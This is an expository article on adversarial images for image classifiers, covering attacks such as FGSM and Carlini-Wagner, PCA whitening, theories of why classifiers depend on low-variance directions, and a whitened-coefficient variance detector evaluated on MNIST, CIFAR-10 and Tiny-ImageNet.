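# Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Images Through Low-Variance Principal Components

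## Adversarial images, principal components and whitening

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Defenders have tried to build classifiers that still give the right label and detectors that flag the altered picture. One line of work on both uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and least. This work began with *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which reported that adversarial images put abnormal weight on the directions of least variation.

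### The images and the networks

Most of the experiments use one of two public collections of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so every image can be treated as a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST is much easier to classify. The networks attacked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had an accuracy of 99.4% on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10.

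In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of all the pixels, with a separate weight for each, so the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. When the picture shifts, the filter responses shift with it, which suits photographs. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports that, with one plain training recipe on CIFAR-10, a fully connected network reached 47.8% accuracy and a convolutional network that averages its filter responses over the whole picture reached 80.3%.

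### How attackers make adversarial images

Let $x$ be an image, represented as a vector of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $x'$ be the altered image. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$, and the distortion is its Euclidean (L2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For example, changing one grayscale pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label.

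Adversarial perturbations can cause more errors than much larger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made adversarial digits that a small MNIST network misclassified every time. The average change was about 0.06 per pixel, a distortion of roughly 1.8 over the whole image. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Szegedy and colleagues also found that some images made to fool one network fooled others, even networks trained on different data. This property, known as transfer, lets an attacker fool a network without access to it.

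The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needs one step. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the training loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and sets

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

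The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small steps do so much damage using a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ pixels. If each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect increases with the number of pixels even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%. A common variant, the iterative attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

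FGSM is fast, but it spends distortion freely. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ a digit's perturbation has length $0.25 \times \sqrt{784} = 7$, before any clipping to the valid pixel range. The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest perturbation that works. It uses the logits $Z(x)_i$, the raw scores, one per class, that a network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. For a target class $t$, the C&W attack uses gradient descent to minimise

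$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The first term is the squared distortion. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling once the two scores are equal, and after that only a smaller perturbation can lower the objective. With a positive $\kappa$, the loss keeps falling until the target's score exceeds the other by $\kappa$, which increases the distortion but produces images that transfer better to other networks.

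The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search overshoots and distorts the image more than necessary, so the attacker finds it by binary search. The attack uses logits because probabilities are nearly flat around a clean image and then climb steeply. For one loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one, so no single $c$ suits both. To keep pixels within range, they write each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$ and search over $v$. With target classes picked at random, the attack succeeded every time, at a mean distortion of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. FGSM, also tested with random targets and allowed any $\epsilon$, succeeded 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10.

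### Principal components of a set of images

PCA starts from a training set $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean image $\mu$. Subtract the mean from every image, then form the covariance matrix and split it into eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (x_k - \mu)(x_k - \mu)^\top = U \Lambda U^\top.$$

The columns $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $U$ are the principal components, which are orthogonal unit vectors in pixel space. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$, which are the variances of the training images along these components. Component $i$'s share of the total variance is $\lambda_i$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

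Any image $x$ then also has coordinates $z = U^\top(x - \mu)$, where $z_i$ is the amount of component $i$ in the image, and $x = \mu + Uz$ recovers the pixels exactly. The change of coordinates is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so it preserves lengths. A perturbation $\delta$ has coordinates $U^\top \delta$, because the mean cancels, and their squares add up to the squared distortion. We can therefore measure the share of an attacker's distortion that falls on each component.

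A component has as many entries as an image has pixels, so it can be displayed as an image. For MNIST, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls these images "eigen-digits". The early ones look like broad features of handwriting. Gupta (2026), in *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits*, interprets the first as overall stroke thickness, the second as slant and curvature, and the fourth to seventh as symmetries, loops and the filled or empty centre. In that sample of 5,000 digits, the first 10 components accounted for about half the variance and the first 50 for over 80%. The last components don't resemble handwriting. The border of an MNIST image is almost always black, and Carlini and Wagner found that the last components were concentrated on those border pixels. The final 74 together contributed less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance, which is zero up to rounding error.

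Photographs have no empty border, and their components look more like waves. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) shows that the components of 400,000 small patches of natural images resemble sinusoids of different frequencies. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues matched each component of CIFAR-10 to the frequency it most resembles and found that low-variance components correspond to high spatial frequencies. So a high-variance component of a set of photographs is something like a smooth change in brightness across the frame, and a low-variance one is something like a fine ripple.

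PCA coordinates are ordered but have no spatial layout, so coordinates 40 and 41 are not neighbours in an image. Carlini and Wagner point out that a convolutional network therefore cannot use them directly. A defender who wants to use such a network has to rotate the coordinates back into pixels first.

Researchers name principal components in opposite ways, which has caused confusion. Components are usually numbered from highest variance to lowest, so MNIST's component 1 has the most variance and component 784 the least. Hendrycks and Gimpel follow this convention and call the low-variance components "later" or "lower-ranked", while Carlini and Wagner call the same components "larger", meaning that their index numbers are larger. *An Infinite Dimensional Analysis of Kernel Principal Components* (2019) reverses the order and displays an image's components by increasing eigenvalue. The term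 "low-variance component" avoids this ambiguity.

### Whitening

Raw coordinates are hard to compare, because a value of 5 may be ordinary along component 1 and unheard of along component 700. PCA whitening puts them on one scale by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde z = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - \mu), \qquad \tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

Over the training set, the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. They correspond to principal components rather than pixels, so they look like noise when laid out on a pixel grid. ZCA whitening (for "zero-phase components analysis") adds a rotation back to pixel space, $U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x - \mu)$, and a photograph whitened this way is still recognisable. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) proved that, of the infinitely many transformations that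 whiten a dataset, ZCA keeps the data closest to the original in average squared distance.

Two pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a set of two-pixel images, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, has mean $(100, 100)$ and that the pixels nearly always rise and fall together:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Component 1 is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the shared brightness, with variance 100 and standard deviation 10. Component 2 is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the difference between the pixels, with variance 1 and standard deviation 1. Suppose both pixels of a clean image $(114, 112)$ change by 3, either in the same direction or in opposite directions.

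| Image | Pixels | PCA coordinates | PCA-whitened | ZCA-whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (114, 112) | (18.4, 1.4) | (1.84, 1.41) | (2.3, 0.3) |
| Both pixels up by 3 | (117, 115) | (22.6, 1.4) | (2.26, 1.41) | (2.6, 0.6) |
| One up by 3, one down by 3 | (117, 109) | (18.4, 5.7) | (1.84, 5.66) | (5.3, −2.7) |

Both changes have the same distortion, $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$. The shared change moves the whitened image by 0.42 standard deviations along component 1. The opposed change moves it by 4.2 along component 2, ten times as far, and leaves it 5.7 standard deviations from the mean, well outside the range of ordinary images in this set. The ZCA column shows the same jump in pixel values, because here ZCA whitening comes close to subtracting each pixel's neighbour from it.

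When $\lambda_i$ is almost zero, as it is for the last components of MNIST, dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ turns even a tiny stray value on a border pixel into a very large whitened coordinate. Practitioners, including Lee and colleagues, often cap this magnification by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue before dividing. Even with that constant, whitening magnifies whatever lies along low-variance components, whether it is harmless sensor noise or an attack.

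### What the attacker knows, and how researchers score a detector

A result about a defence is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that any defence exists and attacks the classifier alone. A perfect-knowledge, or white-box, attacker has every parameter of both the classifier and the defence, and can write a loss function that penalises both being detected and failing to fool the classifier. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, attacks it, and relies on the attack transferring to the real one. An attack designed against a known defence, with full or limited knowledge, is called adaptive. The zero-knowledge attack is the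 weakest test, so a defence that fails it needs no further testing.

A detector gives each image a score, and the defender flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. Plotting the share of adversarial images caught against the share of clean images flagged, for every possible threshold, gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel use the AUROC because it doesn't require them to choose a threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. If two clean images score 1 and 3 and two adversarial images score 2 and 4, the adversarial image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

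AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is in practice. When clean images vastly outnumber adversarial ones, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections, and AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the ratio of clean to adversarial images. An AUROC also applies only to the attack that produced the test images, so a detector with an AUROC of 100% against FGSM may do no better than chance against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

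## Why a classifier might depend on directions in which images hardly vary

If adversarial images put abnormal weight on low-variance components, classifiers presumably respond strongly to those components. That would be odd, because a direction along which clean images barely vary seems to offer little help in telling a 3 from a 7. The low-variance account is the hypothesis that classifiers depend on such directions anyway, and that this is why small perturbations fool them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued for this hypothesis from the geometry of the boundary between classes. In 2017 Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal argued for it from the size of the weights.

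Both arguments start from linear classifiers. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $s(x) = w^\top x + w_0$ and picks the class by the sign of the score. The images with a score of zero form its boundary, a flat surface perpendicular to the weight vector $w$, and an image's distance from that surface is $|s(x)| / \|w\|$. The smallest attack, measured by Euclidean length, is therefore a perturbation parallel to $w$ whose length is the image's distance from the boundary.

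### A boundary that runs alongside the data

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to high dimension, since many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Tanay and Griffin objected that the weighted sum of the clean image also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a distortion of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible on the larger images.

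They also built a classification problem that had 10,000 pixels per image but no adversarial images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly, so an attacker could change the label only by lightening a black right half past mid-grey, which anyone would notice. Tanay (2018) later wrote in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial images to exist.

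Their own explanation starts from the observation that images fill only a thin region of pixel space. The classifier's boundary has to separate the two classes within that region, but it also extends outside it, where no training images constrain it. If the images were dots on a sheet of paper, with one class on the left and the other on the right, the boundary would be a pane of glass that cuts through the paper along the line between them. The pane separates the dots equally well whether it stands upright or leans until it is almost flat against the paper. When it leans that far, every dot has glass just above or below it, so a small push off the paper toward the glass moves a dot across the boundary. Random noise seldom does this, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random push has almost no component in any one direction.

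### Measuring the tilt

To say how far a boundary leans, Tanay and Griffin needed an upright one to compare it with. They chose the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose mean image is closer. If the class means are $m_A$ and $m_B$, its weight vector points along the line between them, $d = m_B - m_A$. The deviation angle $\varphi$ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that line:

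$$\cos\varphi = \frac{w^\top d}{\|w\|\,\|d\|}.$$

Their measure of vulnerability, adversarial strength, uses mirror images. Reflect the mean image $m_A$ in the boundary to get $m_A'$, the nearest image to which the classifier gives an equally large score of the opposite sign. The strength of the adversarial images affecting class A is

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\|m_B - m_A'\|}{\|m_A - m_A'\|}\right).$$

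If the mirror image lands on the other class's mean, the strength is zero: the attacker has to turn a typical 3 into a typical 7. If the mirror image almost coincides with the original, the strength approaches 90 degrees. When the boundary passes midway between the two means, this expression reduces to the deviation angle itself. A simpler version of the result comes from Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. With equally many training images in each class, their mean distance to the boundary is

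$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|m_B - m_A\|\cos\varphi,$$

where misclassified images count as negative distances. The distance between the class means is fixed by the data, so on a given training set this average depends only on the angle.

Low variance matters because it makes tilting nearly free. Suppose the boundary leans towards a direction $z$ at right angles to the line between the means. Let $v_z$ be the variance of the data along $z$, and $v_\perp$ the variance along the part of the weight vector perpendicular to $z$. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, then increasing the inclination from $\alpha$ to $\beta$ changes the label of a share

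$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\beta\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\alpha\right)\right]$$

of the images. Tanay and Griffin give the case $v_\perp = 1$, $v_z = 10^{-6}$, with the inclination rising from 9 to 81 degrees. Only 0.2% of the labels change, while the mean distance to the boundary falls to 16% of its former value. With no variance at all along $z$, no labels change, and the boundary can come as close to the data as one likes.

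Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately made a classifier depend on a direction in which images hardly vary. They took a linear classifier for 3s and 7s and added more and more weight along the last principal component of MNIST. The test error stayed at 2.0%, but smaller and smaller perturbations were enough to fool the classifier. So a classifier can be vulnerable because of a low-variance component alone. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such a classifier, because they added the weight on this useless component themselves.

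### What makes training tilt the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attribute this dependence to overfitting. Some unusual training images fall on the wrong side of any boundary close to the upright one. But with hundreds of directions available, those few images often happen to differ slightly from the rest along a low-variance direction. A large weight on that direction magnifies the difference until it outweighs everything else, which lowers the training error. Regularisation discourages this by penalising large weights during training.

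They first showed the effect in their black-and-white toy problem. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. Any classifier was bound to get half of these wrong, so the lowest achievable error on new images was 2.5%. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin. With regularisation, the SVM deviated by about 3 degrees and had a training error of 2.2%. Without it, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and deviated by 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised SVM were barely visible and looked like fine-grained noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs.

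The MNIST experiment, again on 3s and 7s, is closer to practice. An SVM's constant $C$ sets how heavily training penalises images that are misclassified or inside the margin, so a small $C$ means strong regularisation. Tanay and Griffin tried seven values, from $10^{-5}$ to $10$. As regularisation weakened, the deviation angle rose steadily from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at $C = 10^{-2}$. From $10^{-1}$ upwards, training error approached zero and test error rose, the usual signs of overfitting.

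They set aside the direction between the class means and ran PCA on the remaining 783 dimensions to see how the weight was distributed. They sorted the components by variance into 27 groups of 29 and measured the weight in each group. From $C = 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, the high-variance groups had the most weight. From $10^{-1}$ upwards, the weight shifted towards low-variance groups, and the weight vector began to look like random noise.

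The SVM never gave any weight to the last five groups of directions, where the data had no variance, because a coordinate with the same value in every training image cannot help it fit an outlying 3. Training therefore puts weight on directions with little variance but not on those with none, even though tilting the decision boundary along the latter would have the least effect on how the training images are classified.

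This is good evidence about linear classifiers on one pair of digits. For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that a curved equivalent of tilting might be responsible, because the perturbations that fool those networks are also faint and fine-grained. In their 2018 article, they reported that stronger regularisation helped a small network on MNIST, but that in their experience it helped less as networks became more non-linear. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) also connects vulnerability to low-variance directions, but through the slow progress of gradient descent along them.

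### The weight a low-variance component needs

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal's argument does without stray training images. Write the linear score in PCA coordinates, $s = \sum_i w_i z_i$ plus a constant, where $z_i$ has variance $\lambda_i$. Across the dataset, component $i$ makes the score vary with a standard deviation of $|w_i|\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. For every component to have the same influence on the output, this product has to be the same for all of them, so

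$$|w_i| \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

A component with a ten-thousandth of another's variance needs a hundred times the weight to have the same effect on a linear classifier's score. An attacker who moves an image by a small amount $\epsilon$ along component $i$ changes the score by $|w_i|\epsilon$, however little clean images vary along it. The best attack runs parallel to the weight vector, so most of its distortion falls on the components with the largest weights, which are the ones with the least variance.

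Bhagoji and colleagues supported this with a plot of weights against variance for a classifier trained on MNIST. The weights tended to be larger on components with less variance, though the first component was an exception.

The inverse-square-root rule holds only if every component influences the classifier's output equally, which need not be the case. In the most accurate SVM in Tanay and Griffin's MNIST experiment, the weight in each group of components was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data there, so groups with less variance got less weight. Under that pattern, a component with a tenth of the standard deviation has a tenth of the weight and a hundredth of the influence. This result doesn't rule out dependence on low-variance components, since weaker regularisation shifted the same kind of classifier towards them.

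Whitening the data before training can make a classifier depend on low-variance directions. A weight of 1 on a whitened coordinate equals a weight of $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ in the original units, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$. A penalty on the whitened weights treats all components alike, so it no longer discourages huge weights on the original low-variance coordinates. When Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on whitened digits, its test error was 1.5% and its deviation angle was 90 degrees to two decimal places. Rounding errors had left traces of variance on components that should have had none, and whitening had magnified them until they dominated the weights. An attacker could change the label with a distortion of around $10^{-18}$. Capping the magnification would have prevented this extreme case, but it shows that a classifier can have a low test error and a badly tilted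 boundary.

### An example with two directions

Suppose that images have two coordinates and that the two class means are $(1, 0.05)$ and $(-1, -0.05)$. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ uses only the first coordinate. It gives the first mean a score of 1, and since its weight vector has length 1, that mean is at distance 1 from the boundary.

A classifier with weights $(1, 20)$ uses both directions equally, following Bhagoji and colleagues' rule. Each direction contributes 1 to the score of the first mean, for a total of 2. But the weight vector has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 20^2} \approx 20.02$, so the distance to the boundary is $2 / 20.02 \approx 0.1$. Compared with using only the first direction, the score is twice as large, but the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is about ten times smaller.

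A designer might still prefer the second classifier. Suppose the classes are equally common and the images in each class are normally distributed around their mean, independently in the two directions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 0.025 in the second. The classifiers then compare as follows.

| Weights | Deviation angle | Distance from class mean to boundary | Error rate on clean images |
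|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.05), nearest centroid | 0° | 1.00 | 2.2% |
| (1, 0) | 3° | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| (1, 20) | 84° | 0.10 | 0.2% |

With this scatter, $(1, 20)$ is the most accurate linear classifier possible, so its reliance on the second direction is not due to overfitting. The data vary little in that direction, but it is just as informative as the first, and a classifier that ignores it makes about ten times as many mistakes.

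Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy covers both cases. Type 1 adversarial images come from a tilt that improves accuracy, and type 2 from further tilt that does not. Better regularisation could remove type 2 without reducing accuracy, whereas removing type 1 means giving up information that helps the classifier. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks are affected by type 2. Bhagoji and colleagues' argument is consistent with either type.

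### What the account predicts

If this account is right, an attack should noticeably change the tail, meaning an image's coordinates along the low-variance components. Under the inverse-square-root rule, a perturbation parallel to the weights has coordinates that grow as $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Whitening divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so the whitened perturbation grows as $1/\lambda_i$. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, its coordinate changes ten times as much in original units and a hundred times as much after whitening. In the two-direction example, the smallest successful attack on the classifier with weights $(1, 20)$ moves a mean image by 1.8 standard deviations of the whole dataset along the second direction and by less than 0.005 along the first.

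This account explains which directions the perturbation takes, but a test that looks only for abnormally large tail coordinates also needs the perturbation to push them outside their usual range. In the example, the attacked image ends up at about $-0.05$ in the second direction, which is an ordinary value for the other class. A detector would have to notice that the first coordinate is typical of one class and the second is typical of the other. The SVMs trained on raw pixels put no weight on components without variance, so any effect of the perturbation on the very last components of MNIST would need another explanation.

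Removing the low-variance components should also force an attacker to make larger changes to an image. Without the second direction, the classifier in the example must use weights $(1, 0)$. The perturbation needed to cross the boundary then grows from 0.1 to 1, while the error rate on clean images rises from 0.2% to 2.3%. This is the reasoning behind the projection defence, which keeps only the first $K$ principal components of every image before classifying it. The attacker can still cross the boundary using the remaining components, one of which always has the least variance, so the size of the gain depends on the choice of $K$.

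## Detecting adversarial images by the variance of whitened coefficients

In the August 2016 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel whitened adversarial images to reveal perturbations too faint to notice in the original pictures. In the 2017 version, they used whitening for detection. Their whitened-tail detector reduces an image's last whitened coordinates to a single number.

### How the test works

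The defender runs PCA once on the training images and stores the mean image $\mu$, the components $u_i$ and their variances $\lambda_i$. Each new image $x$ then gets whitened coefficients

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{u_i^\top (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + 10^{-11}}},$$

where the small constant prevents division by zero. The detector discards the first $k$ coefficients and computes the variance of the remaining $m$:

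$$v(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i > k}\left(\tilde z_i - \bar z\right)^2,$$

with $\bar z$ the average of those $m$ entries. If $v(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image. This variance is taken across the entries of a single image, whereas $\lambda_i$ is the variance of one coordinate across many images.

Suppose a tail had only four entries, 0.9, −1.2, 0.4 and −0.8. Their variance is 0.7. If an attack shifts them by 3, 4, −5 and −2, they become 3.9, 2.8, −4.6 and −2.8, and the variance rises to 13. The average would be a poor test because it stays the same when the positive and negative shifts cancel, as they do here.

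Hendrycks and Gimpel start the tail of coefficients at entry 700 for MNIST, 2,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 pixel colour photographs. The tails hold little of the variance in each collection. On Tiny-ImageNet, the first 5,000 components hold 99.92% of the variance, so the tail holds less than 0.08%.

The detector does not use the classifier. It needs one multiplication by a fixed matrix per image, and a defender can set the threshold using only clean images. The same detector could therefore protect several networks trained on the same kind of image.

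### The experiment and its results

Hendrycks and Gimpel attacked their own networks with FGSM and an iterative attack. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM step was 10/255 per colour value, about 4% of the full brightness range. They picked the target class at random and kept an adversarial image only if the network gave its wrong label a probability above 50%. This filter makes detection somewhat easier because it tends to remove images that have only just crossed the boundary between classes, which need the smallest perturbations.

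The test set also contained the clean original of each adversarial image. Besides the AUROC, Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises the fraction of flagged images that are adversarial as the threshold falls.

| Dataset | Values per image | Entries in the tail | FGSM, AUROC | Iterative, AUROC | Iterative, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 2,288 | 100% | 92.4% | 93.5% |
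| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 572 | 100% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| MNIST | 784 | 84 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FGSM images had much higher $v$ than clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean images had an average $v$ of 1.46 with a standard deviation of 2.05, while FGSM images averaged 72. A threshold of about 22, ten standard deviations above the clean average, would have caught every FGSM image and wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of clean images, whatever the shape of their distribution. No FGSM image from Tiny-ImageNet came within ten standard deviations of the clean average either, and on MNIST none came within ten billion standard deviations.

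The iterative attack on photographs is harder to detect. As a rough guide, if the clean and adversarial scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 92.8% would catch about 78% of attacks while flagging 10% of clean images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than one in a hundred flagged images would be adversarial. The AUPR in the table doesn't reflect this problem because Hendrycks and Gimpel tested equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

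### What raises the variance

A perturbation $\delta$ shifts whitened coefficient $i$ by $u_i^\top\delta/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, leaving aside the tiny constant. If the shifts are unrelated to the coefficients the image already has, the cross terms roughly cancel, and the variance rises by about the average squared shift:

$$v(x + \delta) \approx v(x) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i > k}\frac{(u_i^\top \delta)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

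Now suppose that the perturbation favours no direction. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to $\|\delta\|^2$, so each is about $\|\delta\|^2/d$. If the tail components all have roughly the same variance $\lambda$, the increase is

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{d\,\lambda}.$$

The variance of a clean image's whitened coefficients should be near 1, because whitening gives each coefficient a variance of 1 across the training set. An attack increases this variance in proportion to the square of its distortion, so halving the distortion reduces the increase to a quarter. The increase is also larger when the distortion falls on components along which clean images vary less.

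Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, reached a similar conclusion by considering one component across many images. If the perturbation is independent of the image, it increases the variance $\lambda_i$ along component $i$ by at most the average squared shift. The relative increase is greatest where $\lambda_i$ is smallest.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $d = 3{,}072$. Assume a tail variance of $\lambda = 0.00001$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An FGSM step of 10/255 changes every value by 0.039, which gives a distortion of 2.17 before clipping. The increase is then

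$$\frac{(10/255)^2}{0.00001} \approx 154.$$

A much smaller perturbation is often enough to fool a network. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network in 2017, the mean distortion was 0.169. A perturbation of that length adds only

$$\frac{0.169^2}{3{,}072 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.93.$$

The FGSM perturbation is about 13 times as long, so it adds about 165 times as much.

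The assumed $\lambda$ is a round number, but the measured results suggest that it is of the right order of magnitude. FGSM raised the average score on CIFAR-10 by about 71. An evenly spread perturbation of the same size would produce the same increase if $\lambda$ were about 0.000022. The table compares the increases under the assumed $\lambda$ and under this implied value.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Distortion | Increase if λ = 0.00001 | Increase if λ = 0.000022 |
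|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a step of 10/255 | 2.17 | 154 | 71 |
| Every value changed by 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| C&W attack, 2016 network | 0.33 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| C&W attack, 2017 network | 0.169 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Using a single $\lambda$ is a simplification. Ramesh and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 fall off exponentially, with a few large values and many small ones. Since the formula averages $1/\lambda_i$, the last few components contribute much more to the score than those near the cut. If one component has a tenth of another's variance, the same shift along it adds ten times as much to the score.

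### Why a small increase gets lost among photographs

If the 572 tail coefficients of a clean CIFAR-10 image were independent draws from a normal distribution, their sample variance would have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.06. An increase of 0.93 would then be easy to spot, because it would be more than 15 standard deviations.

Real photographs vary much more. The standard deviation among Hendrycks and Gimpel's clean images is 2.05, about 35 times as large. Whitening removes correlations between coefficients, but it doesn't make them independent. A photograph of grass or fur probably has large coefficients along many fine-grained components, while one of a plane against an empty sky has small coefficients along nearly all of them. Averaging over hundreds of entries therefore doesn't bring the variance of every clean image close to 1.

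A smooth photograph can therefore score lower after an attack than a clean, heavily textured one. FGSM raises the score by far more than this natural spread, but the smallest attacks raise it by less than half a standard deviation, and Carlini and Wagner later found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. A variance cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that most clean images score low and a few score very high. The AUROC for the smallest attacks depends on how tightly the low scores cluster, so it can't be calculated exactly from these figures.

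### Why the numbers on MNIST are so large

MNIST's results come from a different part of the formula, the constant $10^{-11}$ in the denominator. At least 74 of its 84 tail components are the border-pixel components with practically no variance, so their denominator is essentially the constant alone. A clean digit's coefficients on these components are essentially zero.

Suppose an attack brightens the border pixels by 0.01, which is far too little to see. Because PCA coordinates preserve length, the average squared coefficient along those components becomes roughly 0.0001. Dividing by $10^{-11}$ gives about ten million. An attack can produce this score just by disturbing pixels that never change in clean digits, even if it doesn't specifically target low-variance components.

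The choice of constant determines how impressive the figure looks. The code in xcorr's *whiten a matrix matlab code* (2011) uses a default of $10^{-18}$, which would make the score another ten million times larger. The separation in standard deviations would also grow, but the images would be the same and the AUROC would stay at 100%.

### Do attacks really favour the tail?

The detector would separate FGSM images from clean ones perfectly even if FGSM spread its distortion equally over all components. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that attacks concentrate their distortion in the directions in which images hardly vary. Showing that requires measuring how the distortion is divided among the components before whitening, because whitening magnifies the part in the low-variance components.

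*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) divided the principal components into top, middle and lowest groups and measured how much of the adversarial perturbation fell on each. Most of it fell outside the top group, as the low-variance account predicts. But the middle group contributed the most per component. The lowest components each contributed little, though there were so many that their combined share was large.

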